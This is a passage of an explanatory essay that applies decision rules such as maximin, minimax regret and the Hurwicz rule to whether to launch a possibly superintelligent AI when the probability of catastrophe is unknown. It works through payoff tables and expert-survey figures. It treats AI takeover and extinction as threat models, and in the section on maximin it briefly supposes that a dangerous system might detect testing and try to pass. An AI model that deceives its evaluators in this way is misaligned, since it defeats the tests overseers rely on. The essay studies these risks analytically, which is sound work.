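# Maximin, minimax regret and precautionary rules for irreversible AI catastrophe when the probabilities are unknown

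## The choice between launching and waiting when the odds are unknown

Superintelligence means an AI system that would outperform people at nearly every intellectual task. Some researchers think that such a system, if uncontrolled, could kill everyone or permanently take power from humanity. Many of them also think that a controlled system would bring enormous gains in medicine and wealth. Nobody can say with confidence how likely the bad outcome is, so lawyers, philosophers and economists have turned to decision rules that work without a single agreed probability. Maximin chooses the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Minimax regret compares each option's outcome with the best that any option would have achieved in the same circumstances, and chooses the option whose largest possible shortfall is smallest. The precautionary principle is a family of rules for serious but uncertain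 harms. Under some of them, uncertainty is no reason to delay preventing the harm, while others require us to prevent it.

If a company or government has built a system that may be superintelligent, it can launch the system, wait while researchers learn more, or decide never to launch it. Waiting keeps the other two options open, and economists call the value of keeping them open option value. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that the world may need "the option to buy time". They added that competition presses every company and country not to slow down alone. So the choice is fully open only to an actor that can make the others wait too, or whose example they would follow.

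### Why nobody can look up the odds

Regulators can withdraw a drug after the first deaths, but they could not withdraw an AI system that had permanently escaped human control. Only the catastrophe itself would settle how dangerous the system was. Tests on weaker or confined systems give only indirect evidence, and there are no past cases to count. *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis* (Farber 2022) groups runaway AI with climate tipping points as events whose likelihood is hard to quantify because nothing like them has happened.

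The lawyer Matthew Tokson thinks people make too much of the uncertainty about these odds. In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024), he concedes that expert figures are best guesses, not measurements, but argues that they rest on partial precedents. He splits the catastrophe into three steps: somebody builds a superhuman system, it turns out not to share human goals, and a less capable species dies out as a result. Machines already beat people at chess and Go, existing AI systems have pursued goals their designers didn't intend, and other species have gone extinct at 100 to 1,000 times the earlier rate since humans came to dominate the planet. Multiplying the probabilities of the three steps gives an estimate of the overall risk.

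Multiplying the probabilities of the three steps produces an estimate, but not a firm one, because moderate disagreements about each step compound into a large disagreement about the product. If reasonable people could put each step anywhere between 20% and 80%, the product ranges from 0.8% to 51%.

Experts disagree by about that much. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports the answers of 1,321 AI researchers to a 2023 survey question on the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 5%, the mean was 16.2%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. (Tokson writes that a majority of experts say 10% or more, which does not fit the 5% median for this wording.) Well-known individuals differ even more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025)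 lists estimates of the probability of doom of 10–20% for Geoffrey Hinton, 20% for Yoshua Bengio, above 95% for Eliezer Yudkowsky and 99.9% for Roman Yampolskiy. Some of this spread arises because they do not all mean the same thing by doom.

A more recent survey specified both the outcome and the date. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel asked experts in May and June 2026 how likely AI was to cause, by 2100, a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. The median estimate was 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. This outcome is less severe than extinction, and medians don't show how much the experts disagreed, but even the median is five times higher under rapid progress than under slow progress.

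Discussion has done little to narrow disagreement about the odds. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, an older study, brought together forecasters worried about AI and sceptics. The worried group's median forecast for an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, the sceptics' was 0.12%, and neither group moved substantially toward the other. Their forecasts that AI would have severe negative effects on humanity within the next thousand years were much closer, at 40% and 30%. The disagreement may therefore be partly about timing, although the thousand-year question also covered outcomes short of extinction.

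Asking language models doesn't resolve the uncertainty either, because their agreement adds little evidence. Kauk put the researchers' question to 241 models and got a median of 10%, with the middle 90% between 3.5% and 15.8%. But 18% of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters, and Kauk concludes that the models probably repeat what people have written.

In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objected that such a figure sounds scientific but has no data behind it. She is right about the lack of data, but that doesn't show the danger is small, because an estimate of 0.1% would have no solid basis either.

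### What expected value needs

The standard way to choose under risk is by expected value: multiply the value of each outcome by its probability, add up the results for each option, and take the option with the highest sum. Let a successful launch score 100 and a catastrophe −900. Waiting, with today's tools and their smaller gains, scores 10 for certain; the 10 leaves out anything that waiting might teach. If *p* is the probability of catastrophe, then:

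Launch: (1 − *p*) × 100 + *p* × (−900) = 100 − 1,000*p*

Wait: 10

Launching and waiting have equal expected value when *p* is 9%. Expected value favours launching below this break-even probability and waiting above it. We can now substitute the researchers' answers for *p*.

| Answer in the researcher survey | *p* | Launch | Wait | Higher value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom of the middle 90% | 0% | 100 | 10 | Launch |
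| Median | 5% | 50 | 10 | Launch |
| Mean | 16.2% | −62 | 10 | Wait |
| Top of the middle 90% | 70% | −600 | 10 | Wait |

The median and the mean of the same answers lead to opposite choices, so anyone who wants to settle the matter by pooling expert opinion must first defend a way of pooling it. The figures are also only stand-ins for what a decision-maker needs, which is the probability of catastrophe if this system launches now. The researchers answered a question about all future AI advances, with no time period specified.

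The difficulty remains when the stakes change. Someone who counts all the future generations that extinction would prevent might score catastrophe at −9,900, which lowers the break-even probability to 0.9%. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration, who put the probability of catastrophe at 0.12%, would still launch.

Expected value can still be useful when probabilities are uncertain. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein recommends a version of it for cases where regulators know only a range. In an example from Sunstein (2024), *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, a regulation costs $100 million and brings benefits of somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion. Regulators should adopt it without asking which figure is right, because even the lowest benefit exceeds the cost. Likewise, if the evidence confined the probability of catastrophe to between 1% and 5%, everyone who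 accepted the scores above would launch, and if the range were 10% to 20%, they would all wait. For AI, however, informed people hold probabilities on both sides of any plausible break-even point.

### Risk, deep uncertainty and ignorance

Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and reserved "uncertainty" for cases like this one, where they cannot. Keynes (1937), in *The General Theory of Employment*, gave examples. Roulette is not uncertain in his sense, and life expectancy is only slightly uncertain. He wrote that "we simply do not know" about uncertain matters such as the prospect of a European war, the price of copper twenty years ahead, or the date when a new invention will become obsolete.

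Knight was concerned with whether anyone can assign a probability at all, while Keynes, on a reading that Sunstein quotes, cared more about how much evidence supports it. Both concerns apply to superintelligence. An expert can sincerely estimate a probability of 15% and still have very little evidence for it.

Later writers speak of Knightian or deep uncertainty when people can list the possible outcomes but do not know, or cannot agree on, a single probability for them. Sunstein calls uncertainty bounded when the evidence confines the probability to a band, which can be narrow enough to be nearly ordinary risk (1.99% to 2%) or wide enough to be nearly pure uncertainty (1% to 99%). The probability range is the set of probabilities that the evidence does not rule out, and the more refined decision rules depend heavily on its two ends. The spread of expert opinion is a poor substitute for this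 range because some experts may hold views that the evidence rules out, and all of them may have missed something.

Under ignorance, unlike deep uncertainty, people cannot even list what might happen. A choice between "success" and "catastrophe" assumes that these are the only possible outcomes, which may be false for a system more capable than its makers. The rules for deep uncertainty need a list of outcomes, so they offer no protection against an outcome that nobody listed.

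### Do unknown probabilities exist?

Some economists and statisticians have long denied that deep uncertainty is a separate condition. Leonard Savage held that a probability is a person's degree of belief, and Milton Friedman, following him, wrote that we may treat people as if they assigned a number to every conceivable event. On this view, people's choices reveal those numbers. In the example above, someone who decides by expected value acts as though *p* were below 9% if they launch and above 9% if they wait. Refusing to name a probability makes no difference, because the person must still either launch or wait. Even Keynes granted that the need to act compels people to behave as if they had made an expected-value calculation, though he did not think highly of the techniques they use to manage it.

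Sunstein accepts that choices reveal probabilities of a kind, as when his two Labradors decide what to do about a strange noise. But he denies that this gives anybody a reason to act on the number, relying on an argument by the philosopher Jon Elster. A political scientist, if pressed, will state a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but Elster doubts that anyone would even contemplate acting on it. Sunstein raises the same doubt about AI. He asks whether the probability that it will produce horrific harm within fifty years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%, and what a Bayesian (someone who treats probability as degree of belief) would base the answer on.

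Experiments also suggest that people's choices need not reflect any single probability. In the classic test, which Farber describes, one urn holds half red balls and half blue, and a second holds both colours in unknown proportions. Most people prefer the first urn when betting on red, which suggests they think less than half of the second urn is red. They also prefer the first urn when betting on blue, which suggests they think less than half of the second is blue. The two shares must add up to one, so no single probability fits both choices.

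A Bayesian can call this caution a mistake, and Farber allows that it may be one in a laboratory, where the subjects know exactly what the urns could contain. He thinks it makes more sense outside the laboratory. When two models of the same process disagree badly, we probably do not understand the process, and the truth may lie outside both models, just as an urn might contain balls of a color the subjects were never told about.

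One popular way to handle unknown probabilities is to treat every possibility as equally likely. Sunstein calls this arbitrary, and the result does depend on how the possibilities are listed. If the list is "success" and "catastrophe", catastrophe gets 50%. Adding "the system turns out to be unremarkable" lowers that to 33% without any new evidence. Another approach is to assign probabilities to the probabilities themselves. If 2% and 30% seem equally credible, the average is 16%, which can be used to calculate expected value as usual. But the weights then need justifying, and the original problem was the lack of a justified probability.

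The Bayesians may well be right about individuals, but a government deciding about superintelligence faces many people with different probabilities and has no accepted way to choose among them. That disagreement is enough to treat the odds as unknown for the government's decision, whether or not they are unknowable. Sunstein himself thinks that pure uncertainty is rare in regulation and that officials can usually set some bounds on the probabilities.

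### Waiting is not free

The best argument for delay is that ignorance can turn into uncertainty over time, and uncertainty into risk. As Sunstein recounts, the US Office of Management and Budget advised agencies in 2003 to consider deferring a decision when data were lacking. The Office also warned in the same guidance, which remained official for twenty years, that delay has drawbacks. In principle an agency would compare these with the value of learning more, but the missing information that makes delay attractive also makes that comparison hard.

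Some of the harms from delaying superintelligence are also irreversible. If the system would have led to better medicine, some people die during the wait who would otherwise have lived. The philosopher Nick Bostrom built a model around this harm in 2026. Holding AI back also leaves other dangers in place. In the 2026 expert panel, the median respondent attributed about 30% of this century's risk of global catastrophe to AI if progress is slow, leaving most of the risk to other causes. Whether a superintelligent system would reduce those dangers is as uncertain as whether it would be safe.

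Deaths from delay accumulate year by year, and a launch would stop them if the hoped-for medicine arrived. Extinction would kill everyone at once, including the patients, and prevent any later generations from living. This difference is a strong reason to accept some delay, but it doesn't determine how much, and a decision never to launch would give up the gains permanently.

### Three ways a rule can come out

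A rule that avoids naming a probability still has to recommend something, and its recommendation may or may not change as evidence comes in.

The first possible result is endless waiting. Under a rule that judges each option only by its worst outcome, waiting is the better choice in the example because its worst outcome is 10, while launching's is −900. This remains true even when safety research has cut the probability of catastrophe to one in a million, because −900 is still possible. Only evidence that ruled out catastrophe entirely would change the choice, and such evidence may never come for a system more capable than its examiners.

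An exit threshold is a stated condition for ending the wait and launching. In the example, it could be that the upper end of the probability range falls below 9%. Agreement on real conditions is some way off. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) proposes surveying American and Chinese experts about the risks and the remedies. It predicts contradictory answers with no clear majority, but expects beliefs to converge as the risks become more apparent. A threshold must also be one that some possible observation could meet. "Launch when safety is certain" would mean waiting forever, because no observation could make safety certain.

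The third result is paralysis, in which a rule forbids every available option, including doing nothing. Suppose the rule prohibits any course that might cause serious and irreversible harm. It forbids launching, because that might cause extinction. It also forbids waiting and never launching, because either might lead to the deaths of people whom better medicine would have saved. The decision-maker will still do one of the three, but the rule doesn't help them choose which.

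## How each rule decides, worked out on one example

The rules all start from the same kind of table. Each row is an option, each column is a possible state of the world, and each cell gives the value *w*(*c*, *s*) of option *c* in state *s*. Someone who knew the true state would choose the option with the highest value in that column. Someone who doesn't know it has to compare whole rows, and the rules differ in how they reduce a row to a single number.

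The technical term for this is decision-making under ignorance, the most extreme form of deep uncertainty, in which there is no evidence about the odds.

Before applying any rule, we can usually discard some options. Option *d* weakly dominates option *c* if *d* is at least as good in every state and better in at least one. In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, the economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) report near-consensus that nobody should choose a dominated option if spotting it takes no effort. People disagree about how to choose among the remaining options. Dominitz and Manski quote the statistician Thomas Ferguson, who called situations with one best rule for every state "rare and uninteresting".

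### Launch now or never

Table A gives years of remaining life for an average person alive today. The figures of 40 and 1,400 come from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) and assume that a safe system would deliver medicine that stops ageing. In this example, an unsafe system kills everyone at once.

| Table A | System is safe | System is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | 1,400 | 0 |
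| Never launch | 40 | 40 |

Neither option dominates the other, so we need a rule.

The statistician Abraham Wald introduced maximin for such choices in the 1940s. As *The Mighty Maximin and worst-case analysis* explains, he adapted it from John von Neumann's theory of games by treating nature as the opposing player. Against a skilled opponent, it is reasonable to assume that any move will meet the most damaging reply, and Wald's decision-maker assumes the same about the unknown state. Maximin therefore ranks the options by the lowest value of *w*(*c*, *s*) in each row. Launching has a worst outcome of 0 and never launching has a worst outcome of 40, so maximin recommends never launching. Because only the worst outcomes count, the recommendation would be the same if the 1,400 were 14 million.

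Leonard Savage found maximin too pessimistic and proposed minimax regret in 1951, in a review of Wald's book. Sinn (1980) also credits Jürg Niehans, who published the idea in 1948. The regret of option *c* in state *s* is the highest value that any option achieves in *s*, minus *w*(*c*, *s*).

| Regret in Table A | System is safe | System is unsafe | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | 0 | 40 | 40 |
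| Never launch | 1,360 | 0 | 1,360 |

Minimax regret favors launching because its largest regret is 40 years, the loss if the system is unsafe. The largest regret from not launching is 1,360 years, the loss if the system is safe.

Savage's minimax regret rule doesn't require a probability, but with two options and two states it picks the same option as expected value does when each state has a probability of 50%. Both rules then compare what we gain by launching a safe system with what we lose by launching an unsafe one. At 50%, launching has an expected value of 700 years and never launching 40. Anyone who follows minimax regret here therefore chooses as if an unsafe system had a 50% probability, even if they think that is far too high or far too low. The two rules can disagree in larger tables.

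### Mixing hope and fear

The economist Leonid Hurwicz, who later shared a Nobel prize for other work, wanted a rule that also took account of the best case. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) traces the rule to a three-page note that he circulated in February 1951. The decision-maker picks a weight α between 0 and 1 and scores each option as

α × (best outcome) + (1 − α) × (worst outcome)

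The Hurwicz rule is the same as maximin when α is 0 and depends only on the best case when α is 1. In Table A, launching scores 1,400α and never launching scores 40, so the rule recommends launching even to a deep pessimist, provided α exceeds 1/35, or about 3%.

It is hard to know how to set the weight α. It expresses how hopeful the decision-maker chooses to be, so two governments with identical evidence could set it differently, and neither would have a reason to change it when a new safety result arrived.

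Robust satisficing means seeking a satisfactory outcome "under the widest set of circumstances" rather than the best option (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2011, *What Makes A Good Decision?*). Robert Lempert and others at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, have used a version of it in policy analysis since about 2000. In one early study, David Robalino and Lempert compared a carbon tax, a subsidy for clean technology and a combination of both. They ran the policies through a model with 1,611 combinations of assumptions about the economy and the climate, and looked for a policy with low regret across them. The combination could do better than the tax alone if, for example, energy users differed in their preferences and could learn about new technologies by adopting them.

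In *Tough enough?*, the philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) examine this approach as a rule of choice and argue for a fixed standard of "good enough". In Table A, the choice depends on where that standard is set. If 30 years of life is enough, never launching is satisfactory in both states and launching is satisfactory in only one, so we should never launch. If at least 100 years is required, launching is satisfactory in one state and never launching is satisfactory in neither, so we should launch. RAND's analysts usually define "good enough" as low regret instead. If regret of up to 50 years counts as low, launching is satisfactory in both states.

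Critics disagree about whether robust satisficing is a new rule. *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2010) argues that Ben-Haim's version is a simple case of Wald's maximin, and that it looks for robustness only near an estimate that may be poor. Mogensen and Thorstad worry about how to measure which option succeeds in more circumstances, because counting each state once is very like treating all the states as equally probable. They think this objection may be answerable when we count probability estimates, since on some views no single estimate in the range is the correct one. They find it harder to answer when we count states, because exactly one state is true and the count then works just like a probability.

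### Adding future generations and a waiting period

Table A counts only people now alive and has no option to wait. Table B includes future generations and adds the option to wait ten years and launch only if the system passes a safety test. Its illustrative values are 1,000 for a long human future without superintelligence, 1,200 for one with a safe superintelligence, and 0 for extinction. Waiting reduces the value by 5, and we assume for now that the test is always right.

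| Table B | System is safe | System is unsafe | Worst outcome | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 1,200 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Wait, launch if the test passes | 1,195 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 5 |
| Never launch | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 200 |

Minimax regret recommended launching in Table A, but here it recommends waiting. Without the waiting row, the largest regret is 1,000 for launching and 200 for never launching, so the new values alone change the recommendation to never launching. An unsafe launch in Table A lost 40 years per person, but here it loses the whole future, while the gain from a safe launch is modest next to what humanity would have anyway. Restoring the waiting row changes the recommendation to waiting, because waiting secures nearly all of the gain and, with a perfect test, avoids all of the danger.

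The first of those steps doesn't depend on how safe the system is, so two people who use minimax regret and agree on every fact about AI could still disagree about launching if only one of them counts future generations.

Maximin ranks waiting and never launching equally, since both have a worst outcome of 1,000. But waiting dominates never launching, because it is just as good if the system is unsafe and better if it is safe. A decision-maker who discards dominated options first, as Dominitz and Manski advise, is left with launching immediately and waiting, and maximin then picks waiting. The Hurwicz rule also picks waiting, except when α is 0, which makes the rule identical to maximin, or above 99.5%, when it picks launching immediately. Under robust satisficing with a standard of 500, waiting and never launching are both good enough in both states. Mogensen and Thorstad would use dominance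 to break that tie as well.

Table B is about the strongest case one could build for temporary delay, because the rules all favor waiting and the wait ends when the system passes the test.

### A test that can be wrong

No real test of a superintelligent system would be perfect, so we can split the unsafe state into one where the test detects the danger and one where it doesn't.

| Table B with a fallible test | Safe | Unsafe, test catches it | Unsafe, test misses it | Worst outcome | Largest regret |
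|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 1,200 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Wait, launch if the test passes | 1,195 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Never launch | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 200 |

Maximin and minimax regret now both recommend never launching. Maximin does so because waiting can end in extinction, which lowers the worst outcome of waiting from 1,000 to 0. Minimax regret does so because launching after a mistaken pass gives up the 1,000 we could have kept by never launching, while never launching a safe system gives up only 200.

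The table doesn't record how often the test is wrong. A test that misses half of all unsafe systems and a test that misses one in a billion produce the same numbers, so each rule gives the same answer for both. Expected value depends heavily on the error rate. Someone who thinks the system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe should prefer waiting to never launching as long as the test misses fewer than 19.5% of unsafe systems. So minimax regret, which seemed to allow much more risk than maximin in Table A, is just as prone to endless waiting.

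Waiting also loses its advantage over launching at once, because the two options have the same worst outcome and the same largest regret. Maximin and minimax regret therefore give no weight to the unsafe systems that the test would catch. The Hurwicz rule does worse still. It scores launching at 1,200α and waiting at 1,195α, so it always ranks launching at once above waiting for the test. It recommends launching if α is above 83% and never launching if α is lower. Robust satisficing with a standard of 500 does rank waiting (good enough in two states) above launching (good enough in one), but it ranks never launching first.

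The decision therefore depends heavily on which states we list. Dominitz and Manski describe two opposite errors. Some people list too few states because they are certain without good grounds, which Manski calls incredible certitude. Others list so many that they throw away credible information, which Dominitz and Manski suggest calling nihilism. Listing the mistaken pass seems right for a system that may be cleverer than its testers. But if we also list a mistaken pass for a test that has never failed in a million trials, we are close to nihilism. Somewhere between those cases we have to judge that a possibility is too remote to include, and we make that judgement about probability before we apply the supposedly probability-free rule.

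### What maximin leaves out

Critics of maximin, including Savage, usually complain that it ignores every outcome except the worst. Maximin would rank an option with 1,400 years in one state and 39 in the other below never launching, which guarantees 40 years in Table A. Most people would give up one guaranteed year for a chance of 1,360 more.

Defenders mostly accept this and limit the rule to special circumstances. John Rawls, the philosopher best known for using maximin, thought it suited choices in which, among other things, people care little about gains above the guaranteed minimum. That could describe someone using Table B, where a future without superintelligence is already worth 1,000, but it hardly fits a patient using Table A who has a few months to live.

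Wald's picture of nature as an opponent is another possible defence, but it only partly fits this choice. Nature has no interest in whether an AI system is safe. However, a dangerous system that could tell it was being tested might try to pass, and the testers would then face a real opponent. This is a reason to take the mistaken pass seriously, but not to treat every uncertainty about AI as the work of an opponent.

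Maximin also gives no answer when every option has the same worst outcome, which is a serious problem when that outcome is extinction. Bostrom pointed this out in his earlier work on existential risk. Humanity might die out whatever we do, so extinction is part of the worst case for every policy. Maximin can then compare policies only by how pleasant life is before the end, and Bostrom concluded that it would have us all party as though there were no tomorrow. One reply is that some futures, such as permanent mass suffering, are worse than extinction, so the worst cases need not be equal. Maximin could then compare policies, but it would favor those that prevent such futures rather than those that prevent extinction.

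The same problem undermines maximin's advice never to launch, which holds only if we leave other dangers out of the table. Suppose we add a fourth state to Table B, in which the system is safe and some other catastrophe will kill everyone a few decades from now unless a superintelligence prevents it. In this state, launching is worth 1,200, waiting 1,195 and never launching roughly 0. All three options now have a worst outcome of 0, so maximin ranks them equally. The largest regret of never launching rises to 1,200, compared with 1,000 for the other two, so minimax regret ranks never launching last.

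A standard repair is lexicographic maximin, which Maskin (1979) sets out formally in *Decision-Making under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice*. If the worst outcomes tie, the rule compares the second-worst, then the third-worst, and so on. In the four-state version of Table B, every option's worst outcome is 0. The second-worst outcome is 0 for launching and 1,000 for both waiting and never launching, which eliminates launching. The third-worst is 1,195 for waiting and 1,000 for never launching, so the rule selects waiting.

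With this repair, the choice depends on how finely we describe the states. A test might miss a dangerous system because the test has a flaw or because the system deceives the testers. If we list these as separate states, waiting has two outcomes of 0, while never launching still has only one. Lexicographic maximin then switches to never launching, though we have learned nothing about the system or the test.

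### Options that nobody takes

Minimax regret has a different weakness. Its ranking of two options can depend on a third that nobody would choose. We can extend Table A, where the rule selected launching, by supposing that the company also has a second system, built on opposite assumptions, that is safe exactly when the first is unsafe.

| Table A with a second system | First safe, second unsafe | First unsafe, second safe | Largest regret |
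|---|---|---|---|
| Launch the first system | 1,400 | 0 | 1,400 |
| Launch the second system | 0 | 1,400 | 1,400 |
| Never launch | 40 | 40 | 1,360 |

Minimax regret now recommends never launching. Without the second system, it ranked launching the first system above never launching. Adding the second system as an option reversed that ranking, even though the values of those two options did not change and the rule does not recommend the second system.

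Someone who favours the rule can reply that the second system is relevant. If the first turns out to be unsafe, adding the second raises what we could have had from 40 years to 1,400, so a mistake loses more. Dominitz and Manski find the rule appealing because the largest regret measures how far an option can fall short of the best achievable result, which depends on the options available. Lempert and his colleagues add that officials want choices that won't look foolish afterwards compared with the alternatives they had.

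This reply explains why the ranking changes, but it doesn't make the new recommendation attractive. Never launching has a regret of 1,360 in both states, so following the rule means accepting a certain regret of 1,360 to avoid a possible regret of 1,400.

Mogensen and Thorstad consider this kind of sensitivity a strong reason to prefer a fixed standard. They compare it to an election in which a new candidate enters, loses, and changes who wins. They argue that it matters even more in policy, because we can divide any policy into as many variants as we like, which makes the number of rows largely arbitrary. They also think regret is a poor measure of catastrophe. If we learned that an unstoppable runaway greenhouse effect was about to make the planet uninhabitable, no option would have any regret, but the event would still be a catastrophe.

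People disagree about whether an enforceable worldwide pause is a real option for superintelligence. Under minimax regret, including the pause among the options could change how a government ranks launching against never launching, even if it would never choose the pause.

### Why no rule has every attractive property

It would be reasonable to hope that somebody could design a better rule without these faults. Theorists began testing that hope in the early 1950s by writing down conditions that a good rule should meet and working out which rules meet them. Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, gives a short proof that no rule can satisfy all five of these:

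- Adding an option never changes how two existing options rank.
- If two options differ only in that their outcomes in two states have changed places, and neither state is more probable than the other, they rank equally.
- Splitting a state into two duplicates changes nothing.
- An option that is at least as good as another in every state, and better in at least one, ranks higher.
- If A ranks at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then A ranks at least as high as C.

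The proof needs only three options and small numbers.

| | State 1 | State 2a | State 2b |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Suppose A and B are the only options, and states 2a and 2b are treated as a single state 2. A is worth 2 in state 1 and 1 in state 2, while B is worth 1 in state 1 and 2 in state 2, so they rank equally. Splitting state 2 or adding option C can't change that. B and C also rank equally, because they differ only in that the outcomes in states 1 and 2b are swapped. A must therefore rank equally with C. But C matches A in states 1 and 2b and beats it in state 2a, so C must also rank higher than A, which means the conditions contradict each other.

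Every rule must therefore violate at least one of them, and Gustafsson lists which.

| Rule | What it violates |
|---|---|
| Maximin | Preferring an option that is never worse and sometimes better |
| Hurwicz rule | Preferring an option that is never worse and sometimes better |
| Minimax regret | The same condition, and also indifference to added options |
| Lexicographic maximin | Indifference to splitting states |
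| Equal probabilities for all states | Indifference to splitting states |

The fallible test illustrates the violations in the first three rows. Waiting ten years and then launching without any test is worth 1,195 if the system is safe and 0 in both unsafe states. Waiting for the test is never worse than this, and it saves everyone when the test catches the danger. But the two options have the same best outcome, the same worst outcome and the same largest regret, so maximin, the Hurwicz rule and minimax regret all rank them equally. Discarding dominated options before applying these rules removes the untested launch after ten years. It doesn't remove an immediate launch, which isn't dominated because it is worth 5 more than waiting if the system is safe.

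In *An optimality criterion for decision-making under ignorance* (1977, reprinted from 1972), Kenneth Arrow and Hurwicz had already shown how this blindness arises. They sought conditions for someone with no information that singles out any state. They kept versions of the conditions above but weakened the dominance condition, so that an option that is never worse than another need only rank at least as high. Some rules satisfy this weaker set, but, as Maskin restates the theorem, they can depend only on each option's best and worst outcomes.

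A simplified version of the argument uses three states and outcomes of 0 and 1,200. One option, (1,200, 0, 0), succeeds only in the first state, and another, (0, 1,200, 1,200), succeeds in the other two. Each option has the same outcome in the last two states, so we may merge those states, leaving (1,200, 0) and (0, 1,200). These differ only in the order of the states, so they must rank equally. Success in one state out of three is therefore no worse than success in two. The option (1,200, 1,000, 0) is at least as good as (1,200, 0, 0) in every state and never better than (1,200, 1,200, 0). Since those two rank equally, it must rank equally with both. A free safety test that caught some unsafe systems would change launching from (1,200, 0, 0) to (1,200, 1,000, 0), but anyone who accepts Arrow and Hurwicz's conditions must consider the test worthless.

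The mathematician John Milnor began the axiomatic comparison of these rules in *Games Against Nature* (1951), a RAND memorandum that he published in a book three years later. He worked out which further conditions single out each rule, and Maskin restates his results. Under the hedging condition, if two options tie for best, an option whose value in each state is halfway between theirs must also be among the best. Maximin is the only rule that satisfies this condition, a set of conditions much like Arrow and Hurwicz's, and the requirement that tiny changes in value don't cause jumps in the ranking. If we replace the hedging condition with a requirement that the choice not depend on the units in which we measure value, we get the Hurwicz rule.

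Another of Milnor's conditions requires that adding the same bonus to every option in one state leave the choice unchanged. This seems reasonable, since we get the bonus whatever we do, but maximin violates it. Suppose we add 100 years to both options in the unsafe column of Table A. Launching is now worth 1,400 or 100 years, and never launching 40 or 140. Maximin switches from never launching to launching, though the difference between the options in each state hasn't changed. Minimax regret makes the same choice as before because the regrets stay the same, which is an advantage over maximin. Milnor showed that a rule must treat all states as equally probable if it meets this condition, prefers an option that is better in every state, doesn't depend on how the states are labelled, and doesn't change its ranking of existing options when others are added.

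Sunstein called equal probabilities arbitrary because the result depends on how we list the possibilities. Gustafsson replies that this objection would count against every plausible rule, since they all depend on the listing. For the choice about superintelligence, indifference to splitting states looks like the condition to give up. It makes sense for someone with no evidence favouring one state over another. But people who have watched a test catch 99 out of 100 unsafe systems have such evidence, even if they can't turn it into an exact probability, and they can use it only under a rule that gives some states more weight than others.

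## When new evidence can end the waiting

A test's record of catching unsafe systems can narrow the range of probabilities of catastrophe, though it may not give us a single probability. We can then stop waiting at a stated point, which depends on the decision rule.

### One number to compare with the break-even probability

Suppose that launching gains *B* if the system is safe and loses *L* if it is catastrophic, and count waiting as 0. If *p* is the probability of catastrophe, the expected value of launching is

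(1 − *p*)*B* − *pL* = *B* − *p*(*B* + *L*)

This equals zero at the break-even probability, *p* = *B*/(*B* + *L*). In the earlier example, *B* was 90 and *L* was 910, which gives the 9% found there.

Now suppose we know from the evidence only that *p* lies between *low* and *high*. Under each rule, we then compare a different point in that range with the break-even probability.

- Maxmin expected utility judges launching by the least favorable probability, which is *high*. We launch if *high* is below *B*/(*B* + *L*).
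- Under minimax regret, we compare two possible mistakes. Launching could turn out worse than waiting by as much as *high* × (*B* + *L*) − *B*, and waiting could forgo as much as *B* − *low* × (*B* + *L*). Launching has the smaller maximum regret if the midpoint, (*low* + *high*)/2, is below *B*/(*B* + *L*).
- Under the Hurwicz rule, with weight α on the best case, we launch if α × *low* + (1 − α) × *high* is below *B*/(*B* + *L*).

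Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, gives a more general version of the minimax-regret comparison. A planner chooses between two medical treatments whose average results are known only within bounds, and picks the one with the smaller maximum shortfall relative to the other. If one option is waiting, with its result fixed at 0, this becomes the midpoint test. Manski adds that a planner who can divide the patients should give some one treatment and the rest the other, so that neither mistake affects everybody. That option isn't available for a system that could kill everyone, including people who never used it.

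Let *B* = 1 and *L* = 99, so that the break-even probability is 1%.

| Probability range | Midpoint | Maxmin expected utility | Minimax regret | Hurwicz rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% to 5% | 2.55% | Wait | Wait | Launch if α is above 82% |
| 0.1% to 1.5% | 0.8% | Wait | Launch | Launch if α is above 36% |
| 0.1% to 0.8% | 0.45% | Launch | Launch | Launch |
| 0% to 100% | 50% | Wait | Wait | Launch if α is above 99% |

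The rules disagree in the second row. Launching could lose 0.5 in expectation and waiting could forgo 0.9, so minimax regret favors launching. Maxmin expected utility favors waiting because it depends only on the possible loss of 0.5.

If the probability range is 0% to 100%, maxmin expected utility is the same as maximin. The break-even probability is below 100% however large *B* is, so no gain could justify a launch under this rule. Minimax regret would allow a launch only if *B* were larger than *L*.

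Minimax regret can also respond oddly when the range of probabilities widens. If the range is 0.6% to 1.5%, the midpoint is 1.05% and we should wait. If somebody then persuades us that we can't rule out probabilities as low as 0.1%, the midpoint falls to 0.8% and we should launch, although we have become less certain and the worst case is no better.

### Why anyone would use the least favorable probability

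Gilboa and Schmeidler gave maxmin expected utility its standard justification in 1989. They started from conditions on a person's choices and proved that anyone who meets them chooses as if they had a set of probabilities and judged each option by its lowest expected value across the set. Most of the conditions are familiar from ordinary expected-value theory. Two do the distinctive work:

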